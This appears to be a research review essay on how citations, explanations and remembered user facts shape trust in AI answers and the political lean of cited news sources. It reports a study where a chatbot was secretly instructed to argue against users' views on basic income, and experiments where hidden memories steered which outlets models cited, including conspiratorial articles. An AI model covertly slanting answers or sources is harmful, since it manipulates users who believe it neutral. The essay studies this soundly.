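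In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more, first without an explanation and then with one. Depending on the test, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source, or indicated whether the answer covered several sides of the topic. Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

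The improvement is large, but only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons. The explanations were also always truthful. Weak answers came with a plain statement that their origin couldn't be traced or that they covered only one aspect, which commercial chatbots don't usually include.

Participants often commented that sources had settled their choice on factual matters, but they tended to dismiss sources on questions they saw as subjective. One wrote that "sources are not needed for subjective questions". A reader who sees the minimum wage as a matter of opinion might therefore ignore the references in answers A and B, while one who sees it as a question for economists might give them a lot of weight. This could be one reason the effect varies between topics, although the study is much too small to show it.

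### Explanations that persuade

Explanations, like references, can make an answer convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people recognize wrong answers. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

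One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers along with either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
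| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures fit poorly with their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against improve people's judgment. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. The reasoning trace did not affect acceptance of wrong answers, and people who saw it were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as those who saw both sides. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

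The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every kind of explanation lowered it slightly, from 47.3% among people who saw no explanation to between 40.9% and 43.9%.

The samples are too small to settle the matter. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of 7 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. This includes the best evidence for showing both sides, a drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%.

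An explanation that argues only for the model's answer is like a reference list that includes only studies agreeing with it. An explanation that gives arguments for and against is like a list with studies from both sides. But a reference can lead readers to a document that contradicts the answer, while an explanation from the same model gives them nothing independent to check. References should therefore be better than explanations at exposing errors, if people open them.

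## Experiments on whether readers notice the politics of the sources

Readers have to open a source to check whether it supports an answer, but they can often guess its politics from its name, as when an answer about the minimum wage cites Breitbart or Mother Jones. This only works if the name is visible and the reader recognizes it and cares about the source's politics.

### Making sources easier to see

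In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu compared ways of displaying sources. They recruited 394 Americans, with equal quotas for conservatives, moderates and liberals, and asked each to write a short essay with a chatbot's help on one of three contested questions: whether the US government should provide universal health care, whether it should regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, or whether the country should allow gene editing that patients would pass on to their children.

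The chatbot ran on a Perplexity model and searched the web for everyone, but one group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the same details (title, website name and a short excerpt) in different places.

| Display | Where the details appeared | Times the mouse rested on a source, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 3.8 |
| Hover card | In a box that opened over the citation | 5.2 |
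| Footer | In full below the answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar | In full beside the answer, level with the citation | 24.0 |

As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, some of the difference is probably accidental. People rarely clicked in any group, averaging from 0.32 clicks each with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list, although each person exchanged at least four messages with the chatbot. The display also had little effect on how people rated the chatbot's credibility, relevance and quality.

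According to the paper, the sidebar made people agree more with the proposition they were writing about but feel they had learned less. The statistical model lets the effect of each display vary with the number of citations the chatbot gave, so the main estimates apply to someone who saw no citations, unless the researchers recentered the count, which the paper doesn't mention. In a later experiment with the same Perplexity model, people saw about 26 citations each. The table shows the sidebar's effect at that number in log-odds, where 0 means no difference from the group without sources.

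| Outcome | Effect with no citations | Change per citation | Effect with 26 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge | −1.93 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Interest in the topic | −2.69 | +0.07 | −0.87 |
| Agreement | +1.89 | −0.06 | +0.33 |

With a typical number of citations, the effect on knowledge is close to zero and most of the gain in agreement disappears. The change of −0.06 per citation isn't statistically significant, so the sidebar may still have persuaded people, but the paper doesn't report whether they moved toward the side their sources favored.

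*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) describes the later experiment, which used the same questions and displays with 372 people but showed sources to every group. Participants had to cite at least four sources in their essays and cited about 5.5 on average. They opened a source only 1.2 times on average with hover cards and 4.5 times with the collapsible list, and the other two groups fell in between. Even if every opening was of a different source, participants cited more sources on average than they opened. They spent between 23 and 69 seconds reading sources, depending on the display, in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes.

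The display had no significant effect on trust or perceived transparency. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, and the sidebar did better as the number of citations grew. For combining several sources, the sidebar was estimated to score lower than the collapsible list below about 22 citations and higher above that. The average was 26, so a typical participant gained little.

Neither experiment recorded the sources' politics or included questions about them. But they suggest that readers will judge most sources by title and website name, if at all, which takes some knowledge of the outlets. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a study of AI answers in Iceland, expert reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga, a radio station whose audience leans nationalist, more often than any other outlet. An Icelander who follows the news might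 recognize the name, but most foreigners wouldn't.

### Chatbots that cite only one side

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments on the politics of sources. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, as rated by AllSides. Each citation was a colored badge, blue for left-leaning and red for right-leaning. The researchers never told participants that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but they did list example outlets: The Guardian, HuffPost, MSNBC, The Daily Beast and Mother Jones for the first chatbot, and The American Conservative, Breitbart, Fox News, The Daily Caller and Newsmax for the second.

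In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| What the chatbot did | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Called a true headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
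| Called a false headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People generally believed the chatbot's verdict, including when it was wrong. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics mattered much less. He and colleagues measure this with Cliff's delta, which compares every result in one group with every result in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first result is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For true headlines, trust rose more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but the delta was only 0.11, which they call negligible. The delta for checking a true headline at all was 0.47, about four times as large.

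The chatbot's politics did matter for true headlines that were bad news for the participant's side. In the first experiment, the regression implies that each extra point of political distance between participant and chatbot (on a seven-point scale) changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × *h*,

where *h* is the distance between the participant and the headline. If *h* is 4, a chatbot that seems three points further away raises trust by about 0.3 points less, or a third of the average gain. If *h* is 0, the formula gives a small advantage to the more distant chatbot. That would make sense if a liberal found good news for Democrats more convincing from a chatbot that cites Fox News, but a direct comparison found no significant difference for headlines close to the participant's views. There was no similar pattern for false headlines.

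Most participants correctly perceived which way each chatbot leaned. The choices in the second experiment are even better evidence that participants noticed the politics of the sources. There, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. They chose before reading any answers, from a menu that described each chatbot by its example outlets, so they were reacting to the names of sources. However, they had no neutral option, and 75.4% of moderates also picked the left-leaning chatbot.

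The experiments can't isolate the effect of sources on trust, because the researchers slanted the wording too. They instructed each chatbot to reflect a left- or right-leaning ideology so that participants could infer its stance. A conservative who distrusted the left-leaning chatbot could have been reacting to its blue badges or its tone. The researchers also told both chatbots to cite one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes if possible, which made the two sets of sources more alike. A verdict of "true" or "false" also gives readers something other than the sources to rely on, but an answer about the minimum wage can't honestly begin with one.

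Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, studied 41,128 notes that users of X had written to correct posts. The odds that a reader rated a note as helpful were 2.7 times as high if it had a link, but readers rated notes with links to highly biased websites, on either side, as less helpful. Those notes may also have been worse in other ways, and the researchers had bias ratings for only half of the links. Yang found no significant relation between the lean of the news sources in AI search answers and which answers users preferred. Readers may notice the source more easily in notes on X, which are very short and usually have a single link.

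### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

Researchers can also change what people believe about the system without changing its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a citizen. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

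Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, with no direction given. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other party's side. For Republicans this meant mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and for Democrats it meant cable news, X and conservative websites. The last group read the same warning and facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party, and saw a photograph of him with one of that party's leading politicians.

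| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data leans toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Same warning, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The drop from 1.20 to 0.86 is a 28% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up their belief entirely also fell, from 34.4% without a message to 22.1% with the stronger warning. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

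ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the loss of persuasion began with what people believed about its politics. Part of its usual influence disappeared once people thought it was on the other side, which suggests that looking neutral helps it persuade. The milder warning is more relevant to citations because it was almost entirely about the politics of sources, and it caused most of the loss by itself.

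In transcripts of the conversations, people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest or brushing the arguments aside. Part of the effect may therefore come from loyalty to their own party, not from doubts about ChatGPT's impartiality.

The experiment also can't show whether people respond to a lack of neutrality or to hostility toward their own party. The general message about bias made no detectable difference, and no participants read that ChatGPT favored their *own* party. If such a message had also reduced persuasion, that would suggest neutrality itself matters, while an increase, which is quite possible, would suggest people want an ally. General warnings may sometimes work, though. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a general warning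 before a language model tried to change their views, and conclude that such warnings help people resist.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's result shows that a company has something to gain if references make its system look neutral. They didn't vary references, so they didn't test whether references have that effect.

### Slanted answers without a warning

People outside experiments are rarely warned about a slant, and they may not notice it without a warning. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for daily use that could search the web and marked each cited claim with a source. For one group, they secretly instructed it to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

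After eight weeks, people in this group rated the chatbot only 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than people who had used an ordinary version. Many people in the group had never encountered the slant. The instructions raised the share who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who heard it because of the instructions was therefore perhaps a quarter of a point (0.12 ÷ 0.51), if the others noticed nothing. Trust in the chatbot didn't change detectably, although people became slightly less willing to recommend it.

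Open persuasion was much easier to spot. When the chatbot spent a whole conversation arguing about basic income, its bias rating was 1.28 standard deviations higher than after a conversation on an unrelated topic. For the hidden version, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations.

The hidden slant also had little effect on people's views, shifting them by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. This is evidence against the more alarming claims about covert bias. But the slant appeared in passing remarks during conversations about something else, whereas someone who asks directly about basic income would read a whole answer on it. Velez and colleagues varied arguments, not sources, and note that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have larger effects.

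### A voter guide with nonpartisan sources

Readers who see an answer as impartial may be right. During the 2024 American election campaign, a research team built a chatbot that answered voters' questions using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and they chose candidates closer to their own policy views.

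The sources may deserve this trust, since a guide that draws on one nonpartisan database has less room for one-sided selection than a chatbot that searches the whole web. But the comparison group didn't use the same chatbot with different sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the sources. People may have liked the guide because it was polite and easy to use, or because it was described as nonpartisan. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent, since the team that built the guide tested it, and that team includes a Ballotpedia director.

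According to a summary of the published study, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), many Americans in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, but concerns about accuracy and bias persist. The team plans to compare a similar assistant, VoteMate, with leading language models on accuracy and neutrality, which could show whether the good ratings are deserved.

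*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, comes closer to holding the source constant. They randomly assigned California voters either a chatbot with access to the state's official voter guide or a traditional digital guide. Voters with the chatbot were better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. The benefit therefore came from the format, which suggests that some of the Ballotpedia guide's appeal may also have come from its format.

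### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the partisan mix of an answer's citations while keeping its text identical. Two experiments used parts of this method but did not vary the politics of the sources. Ding and colleagues replaced relevant links with irrelevant ones under finished answers, and Li and Aral presented identical information as either an AI answer or ordinary search results.

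A test could pair one answer about the minimum wage with four sets of references: none, three left-leaning outlets, three right-leaning outlets, or a mix. Every linked article would have to support its sentence equally well. A researcher could do this by linking to copies of the same news agency stories, which outlets on both sides republish. Half of the readers would also see colored labels like those in the fact-checking experiments. Everyone would rate the answer's neutrality, guess its political lean and try to recall the sources.

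The labels are there to separate readers who don't notice the politics of sources from readers who don't care about it.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three sets of references raise perceived neutrality equally, with or without labels | Readers respond to the presence of references and ignore their politics |
| The sets do equally well without labels but not with them | Readers care about the politics but don't notice it unaided |
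| Both one-sided sets do worse than the mix, whatever the reader's party | Readers notice one-sidedness and dislike it |
| Only references to the other side's outlets lower the rating | Readers object to opponents, not to one-sidedness |

The experiment would have to be large. A researcher needs about 15.7 / *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. Detecting an effect the size of DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning (0.22) would take about 320 people per group, and detecting one the size of the change in perceived bias that Velez and colleagues found (0.12) would take about 1,100. Testing whether an effect of a given size occurs only among readers of one party would take roughly four times as many people.

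Keeping the text identical also restricts the answer to statements that outlets on both sides support, which are usually the least contested ones. In practice, a system that reads different sources will also write a different answer, as in the two invented answers about the minimum wage. To measure the whole effect, a researcher would have to let the text change as well, then compare the result with the identical-text version to see how much the names of the sources had added.

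## Which articles models cite when the choice is fixed

Experiments show that outlet names affect which articles a language model cites, though readers may overlook those names. To test this, researchers have to control which articles the model can choose from.

### Why researchers fix the source pool

When an answer cites one side more than the other, the cause may be the search results or the model's choice among them, and readers can't tell which from the citations alone. To rule out the search results, researchers choose the sources available to the model themselves, usually with equal numbers from each side.

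A fixed pool also makes a test repeatable. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) notes that live services can return different sources for the same prompt at different times, and that researchers can't fix the search results inside closed commercial products. They have to imitate a search tool or paste the articles into the prompt instead.

Chatbots given a fixed list of outlets can still cite some far more than others. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers told three chatbots to draw on ten chosen outlets. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. But some outlets may have had more useful articles on the claims being checked, and the chatbots often strayed from the list. The researchers labelled 62.5% of Claude's sources and 99.4% of Gemini's as "Other".

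Experimenters also need to control the order of the articles. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of product reviews. When the two reviews differed only in their order, every model almost always cited the top one first. An experimenter who always listed the left-leaning article first could accidentally produce a leftward lean in the citations.

### Two articles about the same event

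Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, built AllSides-2024, a set of 1,340 pairs of news articles. Each pair covers one event from 2024, with one article from an outlet that AllSides rates as left-leaning and one from an outlet it rates as right-leaning. The researchers chose 2024 because the models were unlikely to have seen the articles in training.

For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a short question that both articles could answer. Human raters checked 50 pairs and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them.

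Five models then received each question with both articles, in both orders, and with the outlets' names. They had to write an answer and cite exactly one article. The researchers measured the lean with a Citation Preference Index:

(*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*) × 100,

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to left- and right-leaning articles. An index of 0 means equal numbers, and 100 means that every citation went to the left.

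| Model | Citation Preference Index | Share of citations to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 55.3% |

All five models favored left-leaning articles by more than chance would explain, and the larger model in each family favored them more. The paper describes Qwen2.5-14B as 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The model cited left-leaning articles about 24% more often than right-leaning ones.

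The lean is consistent but fairly small, and the instruction to cite only one article probably affected it, because a model that would normally have cited both had to choose between nearly equal options.

The questions also weren't very contested. One example asks how many jobs the American economy added in December, and the articles from CNN Business and Fox Business both give 216,000. Because every question had to be answerable from both articles, the experiment mostly measures which outlet gets credit for facts that both report.

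Dai and colleagues ran the same pairs through standard retrieval methods, which rank documents without writing an answer. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrievers turn the question and the document into lists of numbers and compare the lists to estimate how similar the meanings are. BM25 had an index of 0.75, and five dense retrievers had indexes from −2.84 to 1.64.

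The left-leaning articles therefore didn't match the questions better. But this doesn't show that real search engines are balanced. GPT-4o wrote the questions to suit both articles, so a method that only compares texts should find little difference between them. Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links between pages.

### The outlet's name or the article's text

To find the cause of the lean, the researchers repeated the test without outlet names, then with the names swapped, so that a Fox Business article was labeled CNN Business and vice versa. The index would fall to zero without names and change sign with swapped names if only the names mattered, but would stay the same throughout if only the text mattered.

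| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that names matter more than content. That is true of four models but not of GPT-4o.

A rough calculation makes this clearer. If the index is the sum of a name effect and a text effect, swapping the names reverses only the name effect. Half the difference between the real and swapped results then estimates the name effect, and their average estimates the text effect. For Qwen2.5-14B, the name effect is

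(10.64 + 3.28) / 2 = 6.96,

and the text effect is 3.68. For GPT-4o, the name effect is 3.2 and the text effect is 5.9. Averaged over the five models, names account for about 4.7 points and text for 2.9.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect than either. The researchers also had GPT-4o write questions from only the left-leaning article or only the right-leaning one. GPT-4o's index was 24.44 for questions written from the left-leaning article and −6.65 for those written from the right-leaning one, and the gap was between 31 and 50 points for every model. Some of this gap is due to relevance, since a question written from one article will fit that article better. Still, people who phrase a question in one side's terms may get that side's sources.

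The paper reports that names had the same influence on these slanted questions, but its figures for two models contradict this. On right-leaning questions, swapping the names changed GPT-4o-mini's figure from −13.12 to −9.95 and Llama's from −17.86 to −10.50, so right-leaning names apparently helped an article there. These models may partly match the outlet's leaning to the question's, rather than always preferring left-leaning outlets.

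Telling the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased didn't help. In nearly all cases they leaned further left.

### Recognizing an outlet's politics

The researchers also asked each model to classify articles as left- or right-leaning, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was correct for 63.6% of articles from the text alone, 95.1% from the text and the outlet's name, and 99.8% from the name alone. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 54.4%, 60.7% and 81.3% in the same three conditions.

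Models can clearly identify the political leaning of most outlets by name. Comparing this with their performance on article text is somewhat unfair, however, because each article's "correct" label was its outlet's rating. A Fox Business report on the monthly job figures counts as right-leaning even if nothing in it leans right. Since the text often contains no sign of the outlet's leaning, a low score from text doesn't prove that models miss a slant when there is one.

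Nor does knowing an outlet's politics mean that a model chooses the outlet for its politics.

### Politics or reputation?

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 events and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centre outlets, and still chose articles labelled with those outlets' names when the text came from a right-leaning outlet. Smaller models chose more evenly.

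The preference for centre outlets is easier to explain by reputation than by left-wing sympathy. The earlier experiment couldn't have detected this preference. Khan and colleagues also asked the models to judge by journalistic standards, so a model that picked Reuters over Breitbart may have been following that instruction. They don't take a position on whether such preferences are undesirable.

In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert removed politics from the comparison by inventing the sources. They showed 13 models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, place or product, each attributed to a different source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation. If models treat real newspapers the same way, and the best-known American papers sit left of centre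 on lean scores, then citations would lean left without any political preference on the models' part. Testing this would require pairing real outlets with similar reputations and opposite politics.

Shopping research has come closer to that kind of control. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared products, hotels and scholarly papers that met a user's requirements equally well, and found that models still preferred some websites to others. Changing an item's label from a disfavored website to a favored one raised its chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, depending on the model, and by 9 to 21 points for scholarly papers.

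Song and colleagues also show how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products, and put the name of one invented shop on the better product in 80% of the examples. The shop's name was therefore a useful sign of quality in training, but the models still chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. Models could come to prefer certain newspapers in the same way if those newspapers were often more reliable in the training data, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

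### Ten search results about the midterms

These news experiments used models that are now old and gave them two or three articles, fewer than a search tool returns. Hagar gave ten search results to each of six models from 2026, three from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol). The test system, TRACE, lets a researcher change one part of an AI system and keep the rest constant. For each question, its search tool returned the same ten results whatever query the model entered.

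The five questions concerned the 2026 US midterm elections:

- what their repercussions would be
- whether fraud was likely to play a role
- how voters could stay informed
- whether recent stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, might affect his election
- which party would win the Senate.

Each pool had three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one with a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran every question ten times for each model under ten conditions, for 3,000 trials in total.

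To measure the lean, Hagar takes the first three articles in an answer, subtracts the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divides by the number of articles. An answer that first cites two left-leaning articles and one from the centre has a balance score of

(0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67.

Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one would bring the score to 0. Negative scores here mean a lean to the left, the opposite of what they mean in the Citation Preference Index.

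With no information about the user, all six models favored left-leaning articles, with scores from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means that a list of three had, on average, about one more left-leaning article than right-leaning. If a model picked articles at random, its average score over 50 answers would typically differ from zero by about 0.06. Chance could explain Fable's score, but Sol's is far too large.

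These leans look larger than the earlier ones. Hagar doesn't give the share of the first three citations that went to centre publishers, but if it was a third, the scores would correspond to about 15 to 54 on the Citation Preference Index, compared with 5 to 11 for the models Dai and colleagues tested.

Newer models may lean more, but the article pools could also explain the difference. Hagar balanced the number of publishers on each side, not the relevance or quality of their articles. Most of the articles came from a project that records what live AI systems cite. For three questions, that project had too few right-leaning articles, so Hagar searched for five more. These five made up a third of the right-leaning articles, and some may have been less relevant to the questions.

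The publishers weren't always comparable either. On election fraud, the left-leaning ones included the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and the right-leaning ones included American Thinker, an opinion website. A model could easily prefer the institute for reasons other than politics.

### What the system remembers about the user

Many chatbots store facts about their users, known as memories, and add them to later conversations. In April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that no study had yet directly tested how this affects the news sources people get. Hagar's main experiment tests this directly. In nine of the ten conditions, the system inserted a short memory just before the question, in a message hidden from the user.

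| Memory | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Answers with that publisher in the first three citations | +33.0 points |
| Likes a named centre publisher | Same | +32.7 points |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Same | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | Balance score | +0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance score | −0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance score | +0.123 |
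| Distrusts mainstream media | Answers citing the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points |
| Keeps a houseplant | Balance score | +0.013 (not significant) |

Naming a publisher had by far the clearest effect. When memory named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra put it among the first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%. The user might want this, but someone who likes reading the Washington Examiner hasn't necessarily asked for it as evidence on election fraud.

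Party had a smaller effect. The change of 0.125 is like replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. For GPT-6.1 Sol the change was 0.24, which would bring its average from −0.36 to about −0.12. If the right baseline is equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, the Republican got the more balanced list.

Memories that only hinted at politics did not change the balance significantly. Hagar tested two jobs: college professor, which leans strongly Democratic in the United States, and real estate broker, which leans strongly Republican.

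The memory about media distrust also said that the user was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the distrust from that of the theory. The rise in citations of false or conspiratorial articles came mostly from Opus 5.5, which cited them in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited them. A model could also cite such an article to rebut it, and the evidence for the overall rise weakened when Hagar used a different statistical model.

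Results for single models are generally noisy. For example, the houseplant memory moved Opus 5.5 to the right by 0.133, more than the Republican memory did (0.073). The averages across six models are more reliable.

A user would find this kind of source selection hard to detect, because two people could ask the same question and get different lists that each look ordinary. The Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews in which all twenty participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

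However, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) reports that a user's political ideology had no consistent effect on citations from three models in the United States and Japan. But the study used closed-ended questions and looked at types of publisher, such as primary sources. It could therefore miss a model that cites different newspapers for Republicans and Democrats, but the same number for each.

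### The wording of the answer and the live product

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Hagar measured whether the answers themselves favored one side. A model can cite The Guardian for a neutral fact, or cite both sides and still write a one-sided answer.

Outlet names may also affect what models write. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same articles under the names of nine outlets, from HuffPost to Breitbart. The name changed how the models classified an article's politics and subtly changed the sentiment of their summaries. A model might describe the same minimum-wage story differently depending on who published it. Each summary covered a single article, so the effect could differ in answers that combine several sources.

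Commercial products also have their own instructions, search tools and memory systems. A real memory may contain hundreds of facts, which could weaken the effect of any one of them. On the other hand, the results from Hagar's search tool did not depend on the model's search terms. In a real product, a memory could also change those terms, and therefore which sources the model can choose from.

A live pool may also be far from balanced. If a search returned eight left-leaning articles and two right-leaning ones, a model that picked among them at random would have a Citation Preference Index of

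(8 − 2) / (8 + 2) × 100 = 60,

more than five times the largest value that Dai and colleagues found with balanced pairs.

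## Audits of the political lean of cited sources

Researchers can't control which sources are available to an AI system in everyday use, so they audit it by measuring what it cites in response to chosen questions or in sampled logs. An audit records what users get, but it can't show how much of a political lean comes from the search tool and how much from the model.

### Mostly centre, some left, almost no right

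The citations Yang studied come from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two AI search models and choose the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 32,865 (9%) went to news outlets.

| Provider | Left-leaning (score below −0.33) | Centre | Right-leaning (above 0.33) | High quality, of those with a quality rating |
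|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

(The paper's text has the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows only add up to about 100% as shown here.)

Most news citations were neither left- nor right-leaning, and few went to low-quality outlets. But among the partisan citations, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity, 33 to 1 for Google and 48 to 1 for OpenAI. OpenAI's models look the least balanced by this ratio, even though they look the most balanced by their share of left-leaning citations.

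The ratios correspond to scores of 90 to 96 on the Citation Preference Index. Dai and colleagues found scores of 5 to 11 when models chose between two matched articles. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and lean scores, but a gap this large suggests that a model's preference between equally good articles explains only a small part of the lean in live systems.

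The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian all count as centre here because the scores depend on who shared a website on Twitter. CNN was on the left in Dai and colleagues' article pairs, which used AllSides ratings, so another scale could move many citations from centre to left. But some of the "left-leaning" outlets have little to do with American politics. El País, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the internet-joke site Know Your Meme account for 4.6 of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points.

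Most of the questions in Yang's audit weren't political, and many were about technology, sports or entertainment. Yang found no significant link between questions about the news and the lean of the outlets cited. The findings apply more to AI search in general than to answers to contested questions.

This also limits what it can show about users, because someone who asks about a new phone has little reason to care about a newspaper's politics. Yang found no significant relation between outlets' political lean and users' preferences in 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. The outlets' quality made no significant difference either, while longer answers tended to win.

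### AI search compared with ordinary search

AI systems usually rely on search engines, so the lean of the sources they cite could come from the search engine. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale from −10 to +10, the average cited source was left of zero for all eight.

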